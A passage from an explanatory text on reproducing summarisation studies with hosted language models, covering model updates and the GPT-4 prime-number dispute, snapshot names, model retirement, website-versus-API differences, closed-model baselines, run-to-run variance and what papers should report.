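Providers also update their models, sometimes with large effects. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4. Each snapshot was asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime and told to think step by step. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. The March version wrote out its reasoning, but the June version answered only "Yes" or "No" despite the instruction. Over the same months, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

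News reports took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. In AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the first version of the paper had tested the model only on prime numbers. They tried 500 numbers that were not prime and found that both snapshots were mostly guessing. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the change looked like a loss of ability when only primes were tested.

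Chen and colleagues later added 500 non-prime numbers of their own, and the drop remained. But they drew these numbers at random, so more than half were even and about 19 in 20 had a factor below 30. This made them much easier than Narayanan and Kapoor's numbers, which had no such small factors. The March version may therefore have been good at spotting easy cases but unable to check the hard ones.

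This dispute is about what GPT-4 could do, and both sides accept that its behaviour changed. That change alone can make an experiment hard to repeat. A model that stops following a format instruction, or gives much shorter answers, would get different ROUGE scores even if its ability to understand articles had not changed.

Most changes are probably smaller. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks in monthly and daily tests. Chen and colleagues describe most of the shifts it found as below 5%.

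Using a snapshot protects against deliberate updates. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the model behind each ID stays the same for as long as the ID exists. This doesn't cover aliases, the shorter names the API accepts for some earlier models. OpenAI also offers snapshots to "lock in" a version, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07` for GPT-5. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed only the undated `gpt-6-astra` in September 2026, so a paper that gives this name should also give its test dates.

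Other model names are designed to refer to different models over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that `chat-latest`, which refers to the newest model in ChatGPT, moved to a new version on 7 October 2026 and again on 24 November. If two papers used `chat-latest` a month apart, their results may come from different models.

A fixed model's output also depends on the software around it. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI repaired a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna received images, without changing the models' names, and advised developers to rerun any tests that used images. The fault could have affected summaries of scanned pages, but not summaries of plain text.

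### When the model is gone

A snapshot lasts only as long as the provider keeps it running. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. OpenAI normally gives at least six months for its main models, three months for specialised versions and as little as two weeks for previews. Several models from the earlier sections have already gone or soon will:

| Model | Test in which it appeared | End of access through the maker's API |
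|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Broad conclusions from medical abstracts | 28 October 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Word limits in LIFEBench | 19 February 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Word limits on contested questions | 30 November 2026 |
| GPT-4o | Word limits in several studies | 14 January 2027 |

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in July and August 2026, and by December nobody could repeat their tests through Anthropic's own API. Cloud companies that offer Claude models set their own retirement dates, so a model retired from Anthropic's API may remain available elsewhere for a while.

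Access can also end without warning. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after its launch. The model later became available again, but a study using it that week would have had to stop.

Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires a model, researchers can no longer use it for ongoing and comparative studies. It has committed to keeping the weights of its old models and hopes to make the models available again at some point. OpenAI sometimes lets customers pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown, though few academic groups could afford that for a replication.

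OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models on the same schedule as their base models, so fine-tuning a hosted model for summarisation doesn't keep it available. A fine-tuned BART, by contrast, can be rerun for as long as someone keeps its weights.

### The website and the API

Many early studies tested ChatGPT through its website, where results may differ from the API's because a chat website adds its own instructions to the user's prompt. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's website and apps begin every conversation with a system prompt, which Anthropic updates from time to time and which API users don't receive. The company publishes only one version, used in some chats with web search turned off.

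Websites may also use a user's earlier conversations, a feature usually called memory, or send each message to whichever of several models seems suitable. Two people who type the same request could then get summaries from different models, with different background text in the prompt. Using a fresh account with memory and web search turned off removes some of this variation, but the provider still controls the system prompt and the choice of model.

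Laskar and colleagues found that the website and API versions of ChatGPT can score very differently. They ran 11 reasoning tasks on the website version from 15 December 2022, then on gpt-3.5-turbo through the API. The website version scored 24.73 points higher on average without step-by-step prompting, but only 3.24 points higher with it. On one task that redefined numbers as text, the score without step-by-step prompting was 88 on the website and 0 through the API.

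None of these tasks involved summarisation, and most asked the model to accept a strange new rule, such as a changed value for π. The gap shows that "ChatGPT" is too vague a name for a system in a paper, but because the API also served a newer model than the website, we can't tell how much the website itself contributed.

### Are closed models bad baselines?

In 2023, the language researcher Anna Rogers argued that these problems should change how scientists compare systems. She and her colleagues held that closed models, whose makers don't release them or explain how they built them, can't be meaningfully studied and shouldn't become a standard baseline, the system that a new method has to beat. In *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, Willison quotes her proposed rule that a model that is not "open and reasonably reproducible" can't be a "requisite baseline".

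The word "requisite" narrows the rule. Researchers could still test GPT-4, but a reviewer couldn't reject a paper on a new summariser for not comparing against it. The case for the rule is strongest when the result depends on a few ROUGE points. If nobody knows whether a closed model was trained on the test articles, and nobody can run it again next year, readers can learn little about the new method from a small lead over that model.

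One reply is that many people use closed models. A council choosing how to summarise its news would find a paper less useful if it left those products out. This is a good reason to test closed models, but a weaker reason to treat them as a fixed standard, because the product people use next year will be different.

Another reply is that researchers can store the outputs, as they did in the dispute over prime numbers. Chen and colleagues released all their prompts and the models' responses, so critics at AI as Normal Technology could read the answers, notice that the March version listed possible factors without testing them, and design a better test. Stored summaries would allow the same kind of check. Anyone could rescore them with a new metric or show them to new readers after the model was no longer available, but they couldn't try the model on another article or find out whether a different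 prompt would have helped.

A researcher can also run an open-weight model beside the closed one, as Wolfe et al. (2024) did when they compared three open models with two closed ones. Later researchers can rerun the open model, whose weights stay fixed. If they get the old score, they know that their articles and scoring program match the original, so a different score for the closed model points to a change in that model. This seems the best compromise, and it costs little because many open models can run on a single machine.

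### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a researcher has two chat models summarise the same 50 articles five times each, with these ROUGE-1 scores:

| System | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36.2 | 37.4 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 37.0 |
| B | 36.8 | 35.9 | 37.3 | 36.3 | 36.7 | 36.6 |

System A leads by 0.4 points on average, but its scores range over 1.7 points. B scores higher in 8 of the 25 possible pairings of runs, so a researcher who ran each system once could have seen B ahead. Someone who kept the best of five runs of A but ran B only once could have reported a lead of two points for A (37.9 against 35.9).

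Five runs of each system don't settle whether A and B differ either. The standard deviations are 0.67 for A and 0.53 for B, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.67²/5 + 0.53²/5), or about 0.38. That is almost as large as the gap. Cutting the standard error to 0.2 would take about 18 runs of each system.

Extra runs don't make a sample of 50 articles more representative, just as they don't when choosing a prompt. With a fixed budget, it is often better to summarise more articles a few times each.

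### What a study has to report

A reader who wants to check a set of summaries needs more than the name of the model:

| Detail | What it lets a reader do |
|---|---|
| Exact prompt, with any system message | Send the same request |
| Snapshot name, and whether the test used the website or the API | Find the same system, or learn that it has gone |
| Dates of the runs | Work out which version an undated name referred to |
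| Temperature, top-p, reasoning effort and verbosity, including defaults | Match the settings, or see that a newer model doesn't allow them |
| Output cap and stop reasons | Count the truncated summaries |
| Number of runs, with the score for each | Compare the spread with the gap between systems |
| Retries, and the rule for choosing a summary | Separate the model's first attempt from the help it received |
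| Excluded articles, with reasons | See whether both systems faced the same test |
| All outputs, including rejected ones | Score or judge the summaries again |

Defaults belong on the list because some, such as Claude's effort level, differ between models. A researcher who switched models without setting the effort level might change both without noticing.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* describes an optional feature that passes a request to another model if Fable 5.2 declines it. A study that used this feature to summarise news about crime or war could include a few summaries by Claude Opus 5 in its results for Fable 5.2. Saving the model name returned with each summary would reveal this.

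Published papers vary widely in what they report. Liu and Demberg gave most of their settings, while Pu and colleagues left out even their prompts. Nobody seems to have counted how often summarisation papers report everything in the table. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles reviewed more than 250 papers that used open models and more than 130 that used closed ones, but they studied what researchers did with the models, not how fully the papers described that work.

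The stored outputs are the hardest item to replace later. They are also among the easiest to provide, since a thousand 50-word summaries take up about a third of a megabyte.
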